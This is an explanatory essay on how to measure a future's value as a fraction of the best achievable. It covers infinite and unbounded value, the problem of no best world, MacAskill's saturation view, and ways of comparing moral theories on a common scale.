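There may also be no ceiling. The encyclopedia describes a simple economy whose yearly output is 5% of its capital, and discusses the assumption that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of enjoyment. Under that assumption, enjoyment has no upper limit. The table shows what happens if this economy starts with 100 units of capital and always saves the same share of its income.

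| Share saved | Consumption at the start | Yearly growth | Time until total enjoyment passes that of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5% | – |
| 90% | 0.5 | 4.5% | 161 years |
| 99% | 0.05 | 4.95% | 1,023 years |
| 100% | 0 | 5% (capital only) | never |

Saving any share below 100% is worse in the long run than saving some higher share, but a community that saves everything never consumes anything. Discounting gives the problem a solution. At the rate of 0.1% a year that Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, the best share to save in this economy is 98%, which the encyclopedia calls outlandish. At the 3% that William Nordhaus used, the best share is 40%.

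An example that the encyclopedia attributes to the economist David Gale has no best path even though resources are limited. A community has a cake that never spoils or grows, and each extra slice eaten in a year adds less enjoyment than the one before, so spreading the cake more evenly over the years is always an improvement. Suppose there are 1,000 slices, and each year's enjoyment is the square root of the number eaten that year.

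| Plan | Slices a year | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 10 years | 100 | 100 |
| Equal shares for 1,000 years | 1 | 1,000 |
| Equal shares for 100,000 years | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Equal shares for ever | 0 | 0 |

The only equal division among all generations gives everyone nothing, which is the worst plan. Bliss does not provide a useful ceiling here, because the highest rate of enjoyment the community can sustain forever is zero, and every other plan exceeds it.

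### Overtaking

In 1965 the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed what economists call the overtaking criterion, which compares paths without requiring finite sums. One path is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total of enjoyment is never lower. The path that starts at 7 beats the one that starts at 4, because it is 15 units ahead from the fifth year on. The criterion also ranks the two paths with slowly shrinking shortfalls, since the one with half the shortfall is always ahead.

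A best path, by this criterion, is at least as good as every other feasible path. Gale's cake problem still has no best path, but many economies do. Tjalling Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, studied an economy with a steadily growing population and replaced Bliss with the "golden rule" path, which has the highest consumption per worker that the economy can maintain for ever. He found this easier to imagine than Bliss, since it does not require that people have everything they could want or that capital become useless.

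Koopmans considered only paths that approach the golden rule fast enough, and proved that exactly one of them is best. On that path, a community with too little capital builds it up steadily, while one with too much runs it down and consumes more than the golden rule level for a while. The golden rule level is therefore not a ceiling in the way that Bliss is. Koopmans also counted consumption per worker equally at all dates, and wrote that "mere numbers do not give one generation an edge over another". On the total view, larger generations do count for more, because a gain of one unit per person is worth twice as much in a generation twice the size.

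*On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon* extends the result to a wide class of problems without discounting, in which a best path exists and leads towards a best steady state.

The criterion cannot rank paths whose running totals keep crossing. Suppose one path yields 6, 4, 6, 4 and so on, while another yields 5 in the first year and then 6, 4, 6, 4 and so on. The first path's total is 1 higher after one year, 1 lower after two, and keeps alternating this way forever.

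Some gaps of this kind are unavoidable. A ranking should count a gain to any generation as an improvement if nobody loses, and it should be impartial, meaning that swapping two generations makes no difference. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, cites proofs that any ranking with both properties either leaves some pairs unranked or requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees a complete ranking exists but gives no way to write it down. *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* describes a related result by Koopmans and Peter Diamond that a numerical measure must give some generations more weight than others if it rises with every such gain and changes only slightly when the path changes slightly. *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income* (2026) describes the conflict between the two properties as the main result in this field, and weakening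 impartiality as the typical response.

### Putting numbers on infinite futures

The overtaking criterion ranks futures but doesn't assign them values. Ord assigns values using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. He assigns the infinite value ω to an endless future with 1 unit a year, and 2ω to one with 2 units a year. Removing 1 unit from a single year of the first future reduces its value to ω − 1.

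This makes it possible to calculate a fraction again. If 10 units a year forever is the baseline and extinction is zero, the path that starts at 4 is worth 10ω − 30 and scores 1 − 3/ω, which is infinitely close to 100%. The path that starts at 7 scores 1 − 1.5/ω. A future with 5 units a year scores exactly 50%. The fraction can therefore distinguish futures that differ permanently, but the shortfall is much easier to read for temporary losses.

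An infinitely valuable future can also score almost zero relative to the ceiling. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilization with finite energy could live through infinitely many years of experience if it hibernated for exponentially longer periods between them. Ord estimates that such a future might have a value on the order of log(ω), which is infinite but an infinitely small fraction of ω.

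Ord's method does not settle every case. For the two crossing paths above, which one gets the higher value depends on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the hyperreals. Ord also admits he has no principled reason for using ω as the unit rather than some other infinite number.

### A small chance of infinite value

Even someone who doubts that the future is endless may give the idea a small probability. Any chance of an infinitely good future makes the maximum infinite, so every finite future scores 0%. Forethought's 99.99th percentile can still be finite if that chance is 1 in 50,000, but it is infinite if the chance is 1 in 5,000.

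Even with a finite percentile, *F*, the expected value of a surviving future as a fraction of the baseline, would be infinite. Any act that made survival more likely would then have an infinite expected gain, whether it raised the probability by one percentage point or by ten. Hyperreal numbers allow such acts to be compared, because doubling the chance of a future worth ω doubles its expected value.

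The expected value can be infinite even if every possible future is finite. Ord gives the example of a community that faces a constant but unknown risk of extinction, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1% per year. The community has an even chance of lasting more than about 160 years, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting more than about a million. But its expected duration is infinite, because very low risks would allow extremely long futures. If value is proportional to duration, *F* is infinite even though the baseline is finite.

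Ord accepts that his theory is "fanatical", meaning that even the smallest chance of infinite value outweighs any finite gain. He suspects the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand, so that people may sometimes choose an option that is not the best. *On infinite ethics* points out that accepting fanaticism does not help much, because the hard problem is comparing infinite outcomes, and gambles over them, with each other.

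### Longtermism in an infinite world

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, examine how infinite value affects longtermism, roughly the view that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects on the far future. If the universe already contains infinite value, saving a life does not change the total. They respond by comparing outcomes at each location, such as a person or a position in space and time, and adding up the differences.

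Suppose one outcome has values of 0, 1 and 1 at three locations, another has 1, 0 and 0, and both have 1 at each of infinitely many others. The differences are −1, 1 and 1, and 0 everywhere else, so the first outcome is better by 1. If people can affect only a finite part of the universe, they can ignore the rest when comparing outcomes. A baseline for that part is finite, which supports Forethought's decision to count only the difference humanity makes.

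The same approach works for gambles if our choices make no predictable difference to the infinite part. For instance, after the stars have died, random fluctuations might produce conscious minds forever. What we do today could affect which minds appear, but we have no evidence that one choice would lead to better minds than another, so the possible effects cancel out.

Other possibilities do not cancel out. Later civilizations might create new universes or run infinitely many computations, and helping humanity survive would make this more likely. Tarsney and Wilkinson can still rank some of these cases. For example, a 51% chance of infinitely many good lives is better than a 50% chance of the same lives, if the alternative in both cases is that nobody exists.

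Suppose an infinite population could have either an unequal society, in which wellbeing alternates between 2 and 6, or a more equal one, in which it alternates between 3 and 4. Moving from the more equal society to the unequal one takes 1 unit from every other person and gives 2 to each of the rest. If we count one loss and then one gain, the sum of these changes rises by 1 with each pair. If we count three losses before each gain, it falls by 1 with each group of four. Both orders eventually include everyone, so the sum has no definite value, and Tarsney and Wilkinson's principles don't determine whether making the unequal society more likely would be an improvement. Overtaking works for Ramsey's problem because years come in a natural order, which people scattered through infinite space lack.

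Impartiality between people also conflicts with the idea that it is better if everyone gains. Imagine an infinite population with exactly one person at each whole-number level of wellbeing, positive and negative. If everyone gains 1 unit, there is still exactly one person at each level. If only the number of people at each level matters, the two outcomes are equally good. Most proposals give up this strict form of impartiality.

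Some philosophers would rather change the theory of value. Views that count only people who will exist whatever we choose, or that give little weight to distant strangers, would ignore most of the far future. Discounting makes the totals finite if yearly enjoyment has a limit, but the fraction of Bliss a path reaches then depends on the discount rate. The path that starts at 4 reaches about 97% of Bliss at a rate of 1% a year and 92% at 3%. At 3%, a year of enjoyment a thousand years from now counts for less than a trillionth as much as one today.

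Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. In the example of the unknown extinction risk, if we treat every future longer than a million years as lasting exactly a million, the average duration is about 980 years, or 0.1% of the baseline. If we set the limit at a billion years instead, the average rises to about 1,670 years, so *F* depends on the limit we choose. Tarsney and Wilkinson think all these alternatives have worse drawbacks than extending the total view to infinite worlds, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows the correct extension.

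## When every world has a better one

There may be no best achievable future, even if every possible future has a finite value, because each one may have a better alternative. Philosophers of religion call this the problem of no best world, and discuss it as a question about what a perfect God would create. A civilization with no best achievable future has no obvious baseline to count as 100% when measuring how much value is lost.

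The philosopher G. W. Leibniz argued in his *Theodicy* (1710) that a perfect God must have created the best of all possible worlds. He wrote that to do less good than one could is "to be lacking in wisdom or ...". He pictured the possible worlds as a pyramid with the best at its apex, and thought that God would have created nothing if there were no best world. *God's problem of multiple choice* (2005) infers that God would also have created nothing if several worlds had tied for best, because Leibniz believed that even God needs a reason to prefer one option to another.

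Centuries before Leibniz, Thomas Aquinas held that God could always create a better world. One argument for this is that adding another good creature to any world would improve it. In *Must God Create the Best?*, Adams (1972) sees no good reason to believe in a best world. He also rejects Leibniz's alternative, that God would create nothing if there were no best world, because an empty world is worse than many others God could have created. *In Defense of No Best World* (Rubio, 2019) answers two recent arguments for a best world.

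### No limit, or a limit never reached

An endless list of worlds, each better than the one before, has no best world. If an empty world has a value of zero, the values of the listed worlds might rise without limit (1, 2, 3 and so on) or approach a ceiling that no world reaches (1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on). The fraction of achievable value works only if there is a ceiling.

| World | Value without a limit | Score | Value with a ceiling of 1 | Score |
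|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 9 | 9 | 0% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 999 | 999 | 0% | 0.999 | 99.9% |

If the worlds' values have a ceiling, it can serve as the baseline even though no world reaches it. Every world after the ninth is then near-best by Forethought's 90% standard. Without a ceiling, every world falls infinitely short, so the thousandth world scores no higher than the first. We can still compare the worlds with each other and say, for example, that world 20 is twice as good as world 10.

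Both lists rank the worlds in the same order, and in both every world has a better one, so we need to compare gambles to tell whether a fraction exists. One such comparison is between world 1 for certain and an even chance of a better world or an empty one. If value has no limit, an even chance of world 3 is worth 1.5, which is better than world 1. If value has a ceiling of 1, an even chance of any world is worth less than 0.5, so no world is good enough to justify the gamble.

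### What a perfect creator would do

Adams assumes for the sake of argument that a best world exists, and argues that God could create a lesser one without fault. Nobody can wrong a person who never exists, so the inhabitants of the best world have no complaint. The inhabitants of the lesser world have none either if their lives are good, they would not exist in the best world, and they are as happy as they could be in any world. The choice also does not have to show a defect of character, because in Jewish and Christian ethics God has grace, a love that does not depend on how deserving its object is.

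The objections he finds most persuasive start with a couple who take a drug before conceiving because they want a child with a severe intellectual disability. They love the child, who is happy on the whole. If a different child would have existed without the drug, they seem to have wronged nobody, but most people think they acted wrongly. Whether they did is a question about blame, and the amount of value lost doesn't depend on the answer. If the best world is worth 100 and God creates one worth 60, the shortfall is 40 even if nobody has been wronged.

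Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, replies that God could fall short of perfection without violating a duty. His principle is that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible. If every world has a better one, no creator is unsurpassable. Kraay (2010), in *The Problem of No Best World*, sets out the argument as four claims that cannot all be true:

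1. For every world God could bring about, there is a better one he could bring about instead.
2. If the result of a creator's act could have been better, the act could have been better.
3. If the act could have been better, the creator could have been better.
4. An unsurpassable being is possible.

Rowe gives up the fourth claim. The strongest objection to his principle is that every option violates it, including creating nothing, so God seems to be at fault for the lack of a best world. The philosopher William Hasker argues that nobody is at fault for failing to do the impossible, and that if there is no best world, God cannot avoid doing less than he could. Kraay answers that creating the best world is then not a task at all, but creating a better world than the one God chose is always possible.

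Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994), in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, use a story to defend a creator who makes a world that could be better. Jove, who is all-powerful and all-knowing, sets aside the unacceptable worlds, such as those with lives not worth living. He numbers the rest from the worst upwards and builds a device that picks one at random, which turns out to be world 777. Juno builds the same device and gets world 999, but she is only luckier than Jove, not better. Thor deliberately creates world 888 because it is better than 777. If his rule is never to create a world when a better one is available, he should not have created 888 either, and following the rule consistently would leave him with an empty world.

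Rowe replies that Thor could follow a different rule, rejecting worlds 1 to 800 as not good enough while better ones are available and picking at random from the others. Thor's standard is higher than Jove's, so he seems to be a better being. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996), in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, ask why Thor draws the line there. If he has no reason, he is as arbitrary as Jove. If he has one, it must not also be a reason to draw the line higher, and they doubt that there is an endless series of higher standards, each with a reason of this kind. If there is a highest standard, Jove can adopt it.

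Kraay finds it more plausible that standards, like worlds, keep getting better without end. He raises the same problem for the device, since another device could add one to Jove's result, giving world 778 instead of 777, and would reliably do better. No device can give every world an equal chance, because infinitely many equal chances cannot add up to 100%. Jove therefore has to favour some worlds, and he could always have favoured better ones. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder admit in their first paper that Jove did not need the device and could simply have picked world 777.

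Van Inwagen (2024) defends the creator in *Improvable Creations*. In his example, the Devil tells Susan, a perfect mother, to choose the probability that her son will come to a bad end, which can be anything above zero. She could always have chosen a lower probability, but this does not make her a worse mother. In another version, the Devil secretly multiplies the probability by some huge number and then offers to divide it by any number Susan names. Van Inwagen concludes that whether someone is perfect depends on what they are like, not on whether one of their options is best.

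In both versions, however, the son's chance of avoiding a bad end cannot exceed 100%. If Susan names a billion, the risk is at most one in a billion, no matter how much the Devil raised it. A creator who faces worlds of unlimited value cannot come close to the best in this way. The example also supports part of Rowe's case. A mother who named the number 2 when she could just as easily have named a billion would not be perfect, so we can criticize a low standard without knowing of a highest one.

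### Wine, charity and settling for enough

The problem can arise without God. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983, about a bottle of EverBetter Wine that improves forever. On any given day, its owner should wait because the wine will be better tomorrow, but an owner who always waits never drinks it.

Cliff Landesman later described a charitable trust with the same problem. Suppose its money grows 5% a year faster than the cost of helping people. It could help 100 people now, 105 next year, or about 13,000 in a century. Each delay lets the trust help more people, but a trust that always delays helps nobody, just as a community that saves all its income consumes nothing.

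Risk sometimes creates a best time to stop waiting. If the wine improves by 1 unit a year and has a 1% chance of breaking each year, the best time to drink it is after about 100 years. But if the trust has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, it still has no best date, because waiting raises the expected number of people helped by about 4% a year. After 1,000 years, the expected number is enormous, but the chance that the trust still has any money is about 1 in 23,000. Waiting raises the expected number only if the yearly risk is below about 4.8%.

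A natural response is to satisfice, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of the best. Critics object that this permits needless loss. If one button saves ten people and another saves twelve, a rescuer who counts ten as good enough could press the first and let two people die for no reason. A more careful satisficer would accept less than the best only when doing better requires a sacrifice, such as time spent searching for a better option.

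This answer does not work for the wine, because waiting another day always improves it and has no downside for the owner. An owner who avoided every needless loss would never drink it. But the size of the loss still matters. If the wine's quality after *t* years is *t* ÷ (*t* + 1) of a ceiling, an owner who drinks it after 99 years falls only 1% short of that ceiling. If its quality rises without limit, no date comes close to the best, and any threshold for "good enough" is arbitrary.

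### Finite matter and finite choices

A real civilization has limited matter and energy. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that current physics seems to allow only a finite, though astronomically large, number of ways to arrange them in the accessible universe, and uses this to argue that a given amount of resources can produce only so much value. A limit on value doesn't by itself show that a best future exists. But if there are finitely many possible futures and a complete ranking of them, at least one is unsurpassed.

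Neither puzzle could then go on forever. A bottle of wine can be in only finitely many states, so if its quality depends on its state, it must eventually stop improving. After about 1,040 years, a trust that began with the resources of one star and grew by 5% a year would need more than the 10²² stars within reach, long before ships could get to most of them.

The argument requires the accessible region to stay finite, which depends on how dark energy behaves. Time must also be finite, because even a lamp that can only be on or off has infinitely many possible histories if it lasts forever. Value must depend on the physical arrangements that the argument counts, and the ranking must be complete. Rowe reports that the philosopher Thomas Morris doubts the ranking is complete, because one world may be better in some respects and another in others, with no common scale for adding them up.

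Even if a best future exists, nobody could find it by checking every possibility, because there are too many. A thousand on-off switches alone have about 10³⁰¹ settings. People would still have to decide when to stop looking for improvements, just as they would if there were no best future. They could not justify stopping by claiming to be close to the maximum unless they had some other way to estimate it.

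Forethought's 99.99th percentile does not require a maximum. Because probabilities add up to 100%, the chance of exceeding a given value falls below 1 in 10,000 once that value is high enough, unless infinitely good futures have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. Suppose world 1 has a value of 1, world 2 has a value of 2, and so on without limit, and that their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The chance of doing better than world 13 is 1 in 8,192, and the chance of doing better than world 14 is 1 in 16,384, so world 14 is the baseline. World 7 then scores 50% and world 28 scores 200%.

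This gives a civilization with uncertain prospects a usable baseline, but it would not help Jove. He can create any world he likes, so the probabilities depend on his own choice.

### A ceiling from variety

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft essay that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, MacAskill proposes a theory on which value has a ceiling. He starts from a problem with the total view, which implies that if people could copy digital minds, the best use of fixed resources would be to keep copying whichever life produces the most wellbeing. He thinks a world with a wide range of excellent lives is better, even if its total wellbeing is slightly lower.

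His "saturationism" places every possible kind of experience in a landscape, with similar kinds close together. An experience adds wellbeing to its own region and to those nearby. The more wellbeing a region already has, the less value each further unit adds, and no region's value can exceed a fixed limit.

MacAskill's toy model has a three-by-three grid of regions. The central region is for barely good or barely bad lives, and the other eight are for better or worse ones. A life in one of these eight spreads its wellbeing equally over its own region and all adjacent ones, including diagonal neighbours. A region that receives *x* units of wellbeing is worth *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), so its value can approach 1 but never reach it.

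Suppose a civilization produces 54 units of wellbeing, all from one kind of life in the middle of a side. This wellbeing reaches six regions. Each receives 9 units and is worth 0.9, for a total of 5.4. The table compares this with dividing the same wellbeing equally among all eight kinds of life.

| Total wellbeing | One kind of life | Share of the ceiling | Eight kinds of life | Share of the ceiling |
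|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 5.40 | 60% | 7.59 | 84% |
| 540 | 5.93 | 66% | 8.83 | 98% |
| Rising without limit | approaches 6 | 67% | approaches 9 | 100% |

The model therefore has a ceiling of 9, which no finite population reaches. The value of the best achievable future can be well below that. If a civilization can produce only 54 units of wellbeing, it gets the most value, about 7.66, by dividing them among the four kinds of life in the middle of a side. The future with one kind of life then has 60% of the ceiling value but 71% of the value of the best achievable future.

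The ceiling also limits which gambles are worthwhile. On the total view, a 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing, and otherwise nothing, is better than a guaranteed good outcome. Each repeat of the trade also counts as an improvement, but after 50,000 rounds the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²². On saturationism, the trades stop being worthwhile as the landscape fills up. In the toy model, a gamble between a better world and nothing can't beat a guaranteed future worth 5.4 unless the chance of the better world is at least 60%.

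A near-best future can be hard to achieve even if value has a ceiling. MacAskill thinks the full theory should have at least trillions of trillions of regions, with each kind of experience reaching only a tiny part of the landscape. If that part were a trillionth of the landscape, a civilization with only one kind of experience could never achieve more than a trillionth of the ceiling, however many copies of the experience it made. He also prefers a version in which value grows almost in proportion to wellbeing until there are vast numbers of similar experiences. Small futures would then be valued much as they are on the total view, and might still score close to zero relative to the ceiling.

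The theory has a finite ceiling only if the values of all the regions add up to a finite amount, which they would not if infinitely many regions were equally valuable. An infinite population could also fill the landscape completely, and on one version of the theory this world would be perfect, so no further good life could improve it. MacAskill says that our universe may already be like this because of what other civilizations have done. Humanity could then make no positive difference to its value, and calculating the fraction of achievable value would require dividing by zero. He leans towards using hyperreal numbers instead, so that each good life still adds an infinitely small amount of value.

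MacAskill considers suffering the strongest argument against his view. If the badness of suffering also has a limit, adding more can make the world only slightly worse. Suppose suffering in one region follows the same curve and rises from 99 units to 999. The loss of value is only 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009. A barely good life that adds 0.01 units of wellbeing to an empty region is worth 0.0099, so adding both the life and the extra suffering makes the world better. But if only goodness has a limit, tiny chances of terrible futures dominate again.

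Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that variety matters because it lets people discover what is worth valuing, and that no theorist can map the possibilities in advance. MacAskill acknowledges that he chose the landscape's structure partly to give plausible results. This makes the ceiling hard to use as a baseline. If people later discovered three new kinds of experience, each adding an equally valuable region to the toy model, the ceiling would rise from 9 to 12. An unchanged future worth 8.83 would then fall from 98% of the ceiling to 74%.

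## Giving every moral theory the same best and the same zero

A future filled with copies of one excellent life could be near-best on the total view but achieve only a trillionth of what is possible on saturationism. Someone who finds both theories plausible has two fractions for the same future. To get a single fraction, they could multiply the future's value on each theory by their credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be true) and add the results. But this only makes sense if the values are in the same units, and each theory's unit is arbitrary.

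### Scales without a common unit

Suppose a policy would increase the population from 8 billion to 32 billion but halve everyone's wellbeing from 10 to 5. Under the total view, the policy is an improvement, because total wellbeing rises from 80 billion to 160 billion. Under average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, it is a loss of 5. Someone who has 50% credence in each theory needs to know whether the gain under the first is larger than the loss under the second.

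They could look for a simple case and assume that the theories agree about how much is at stake there. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) show that the result depends heavily on the case chosen. In a world with one inhabitant, an extra unit of wellbeing raises both the total and the average by 1. If these gains count equally, the policy is a gain of 80 billion on the total view and a loss of 5 on average utilitarianism, and the total view will determine the answer to almost every question about population. In a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the same extra unit raises the average by only 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Treating the gains as equal there means multiplying every value on average utilitarianism by 10¹⁰⁰, so the policy's loss becomes 5 × 10¹⁰⁰ and average utilitarianism determines every answer instead.

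Economists have the same difficulty when they compare utility between people. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, explains that if each person's utility scale can be stretched separately, the ratio of one person's gain to another's loss has no fixed meaning. If a woman's gain is three times a man's loss, doubling the numbers on her scale makes it six times, although her preferences have not changed.

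### Best and extinction

The simplest rule gives every theory's best feasible future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, then averages across theories, weighted by credence. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* tries this rule on three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. One sets no limit on value in either direction, another limits both goodness and badness, and the third limits only goodness. "Common-sense utopia" is the essay's name for an abundant, happy and free society that never leaves the solar system.

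| | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Bounded above and below | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Bounded above only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Average | 1 | 0.533 | 0 | −3,334 |

Common-sense utopia scores (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 0.533. On the combined scale, it is as good as a 53.3% chance of the best feasible future and a 46.7% chance of extinction. The 0.0001 stands for any very small number. If value were proportional to the number of stars, the first term would be 10⁻²², and the average would still be about 0.533.

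The average matches none of the three views. On the unbounded view, the gamble is more than 5,000 times as good as common-sense utopia, while on the other two it is two thirds as good. The result depends mostly on how much credence each view gets. On the combined scale, common-sense utopia counts as mostly great if credence in the unbounded view is below about 37.5%, but not if it is higher.

Averaging in this way assumes that extinction and the best feasible future are equally far apart on every view. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "an entirely arbitrary choice". One could instead assume that the worst and best feasible futures are equally far apart on every view. That distance is 2 units on the first two views in the table and 10,001 on the last, so the last view's scale has to shrink by a factor of about 5,000 relative to the others. The last view then hardly affects comparisons between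 good futures. With extinction still at 0 and the best future at 1, common-sense utopia's score falls to 0.4, roughly the average of 0.0001 and 0.8.

The change can also reverse a decision. Forethought compares a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one:

| | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best feasible future | 5% | 70% |
| Chance of common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
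| Chance of extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of dystopia | 0% | 10% |
| Value, with best and extinction equal on every view | 0.53 | −333 |
| Value, with best and worst equal on every view | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The last two rows use the figures from the first table and assume that "dystopia" means the worst feasible future. In the final row, the worst future is worth 0, extinction 0.67 and the best future 1. With the same credences and moral views, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction under one rule and the better choice under the other.

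### Lockhart's equal range

The worst-to-best rule resembles the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). The principle treats every theory's best available option as equally right, and every theory's worst available option as equally wrong. If all options are equally right on some theory, they all count as maximally right on it.

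MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give an example with two theories, each with a credence of 50%.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 as first written | Theory 2 rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Using the original numbers, C beats B, with an average of 50 against 49.5. But theory 2 has larger numbers only because it happens to use smaller units. Lockhart's principle puts both theories on a scale from 0 to 10, so B wins with an average of 9, while A and C average 5 each. This seems sensible, since B is almost the best option on both theories.

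Lockhart defended the principle as a way to make theories compete fairly, just as an election counts every vote equally, however strongly the voter feels. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that theories should not count equally when different amounts are at stake. Telling a small lie might matter a great deal on a Kantian theory and hardly at all on a utilitarian one, but Lockhart's principle scales both theories' values to the same range.

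Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, added that the principle is arbitrary, because one could just as well equalize the distance between the best option and the average one. He argued that fairness can't justify it either, because a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept this criticism if the principle is supposed to reveal how much is at stake on each theory. They think equal influence is a more reasonable aim if there is no fact about how the theories compare, because the principle then can't get the stakes wrong.

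Giving theories equal ranges may not give them equal influence. In another of their examples, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. If the theories have equal ranges over all possible options, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as turning ten billion happy lives into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving a family of four covers about one five-billionth of the utilitarian range. Sophie should therefore tell the truth unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion.

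Absolutism outweighs other theories because it puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of the scale, so an everyday choice can span the whole range. Bounded views have a similar advantage under the best-to-extinction rule. In Forethought's example, the difference between extinction and common-sense utopia takes up 80% of the scale on the two bounded views, compared with 0.01% on the unbounded view. The bounded views will therefore determine any choice about whether humanity reaches such a society, even if we give them fairly low credence.

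Equal ranges still give equal influence in one precise sense. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, observe that a theory has no influence if every option is equally good on it. They therefore measure a theory's influence by how far its values are from the nearest constant value. If distance is measured by the largest gap on any single option, it equals half the range, so theories with equal ranges have equal influence. For example, the values 0, 9 and 10 have a range of 10, and the nearest constant value is 5, with a largest gap of 5. They prefer another measure of distance, which gives theories equal influence when their variances are equal.

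### The zero-one rule for people

The rule is older in economics, going back at least to the mathematician John Isbell in the 1950s. Economists call it the zero-one rule because it gives each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, sets the values in between using the same kind of gamble that health economists use. If living in a small town has a utility of 0.7 for one person, the rule treats that person as exactly as well off there as anyone else at 0.7.

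The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that no other rule is available if wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences. His reason was that when two people each have the option they most prefer, nothing about their preferences could show that one is better off. But he considered the rule unfair, and took this as a reason to deny that wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, rejects his claim that no other rule is possible.

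Sevilla explains that the rule seems wrong because it counts John and someone else as equally well off in the best circumstances available to each, even if John is depressed in his and the other person is happy in theirs. Amartya Sen had made a different objection in 1970, that other rules look just as fair, such as giving the worst option 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1.

The two rules can give different answers. Suppose Ann values option X at 1 and options Y and Z at 0, while Ben values X at 0, Y at 1 and Z at 0.9. Under the zero-one rule, X and Y tie with a total of 1 each. If each person's utilities must instead add up to 1, Ben loses influence because he likes two of the options. His value for Y drops to about 0.53, so X wins.

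Karni and Weymark defend putting each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 as an explicit moral judgment about how to compare people's gains and losses. The numbers need not match how strongly people feel. Under their impartiality condition, if one person's preference for X over Y is as large on this scale as another's preference for Y over X, neither option is better for the two of them together.

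Sevilla's objection is harder to apply to moral theories. John's depression is evidence about his wellbeing that is independent of his choices, and it shows that the rule gives the wrong result. Theories have no feelings to compare, so a critic needs other evidence that their scales do not match. A critic can more easily show that the rule changes its answers for no good reason.

### Outcomes nobody would choose

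Sepielli also objected that Lockhart's principle makes the ranking of two options depend on what else is available. The appendix to *Statistical normalization methods* shows how this happens, using an example with three theories.

| Option | Theory R (40% credence) | Theory S (30%) | Theory T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and C are available, each theory's better option gets 1 and its worse option gets 0. A is better according to S and T, so it beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

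If B is also available, every theory's scale runs from 0 to 2, and dividing by 2 gives averages of 0.45 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.55 for C. C now beats A, although nobody would choose B and no theory's comparison of A with C has changed. This happens because on theories S and T, B is better or worse than both A and C, so adding it widens the scale and halves the gap between A and C. On R, B falls between A and C, so adding it leaves C's lead over A unchanged.

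Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use the same table to show that choices between pairs can form a cycle. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C. They therefore prefer to fix the scales once, across all the choices a person might face. This also allows some choices to matter more under one theory than under another.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively disagree, because a person can often tell roughly how good an option is compared with the few others available, but not compared with every possible option. They also doubt that circular choices are as damaging as critics suppose.

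Forethought fixes its scales across all feasible futures, so the options currently being considered cannot change them, though learning that another future is feasible can. Suppose two theories, P and Q, each have a credence of 50%, and extinction is worth 0.

| Future | P | Q | Average | P after Z | Average after Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.275 |
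| Z | not feasible | not feasible | – | 1 | −2 |

Researchers then discover that a future Z is feasible. It is twice as good as the previous best on P but is worth −5 on Q, so nobody who averages the two would choose it. Z becomes the new best on P, which halves P's values for X and Y, so Y is now better than X, although X was better before the discovery.

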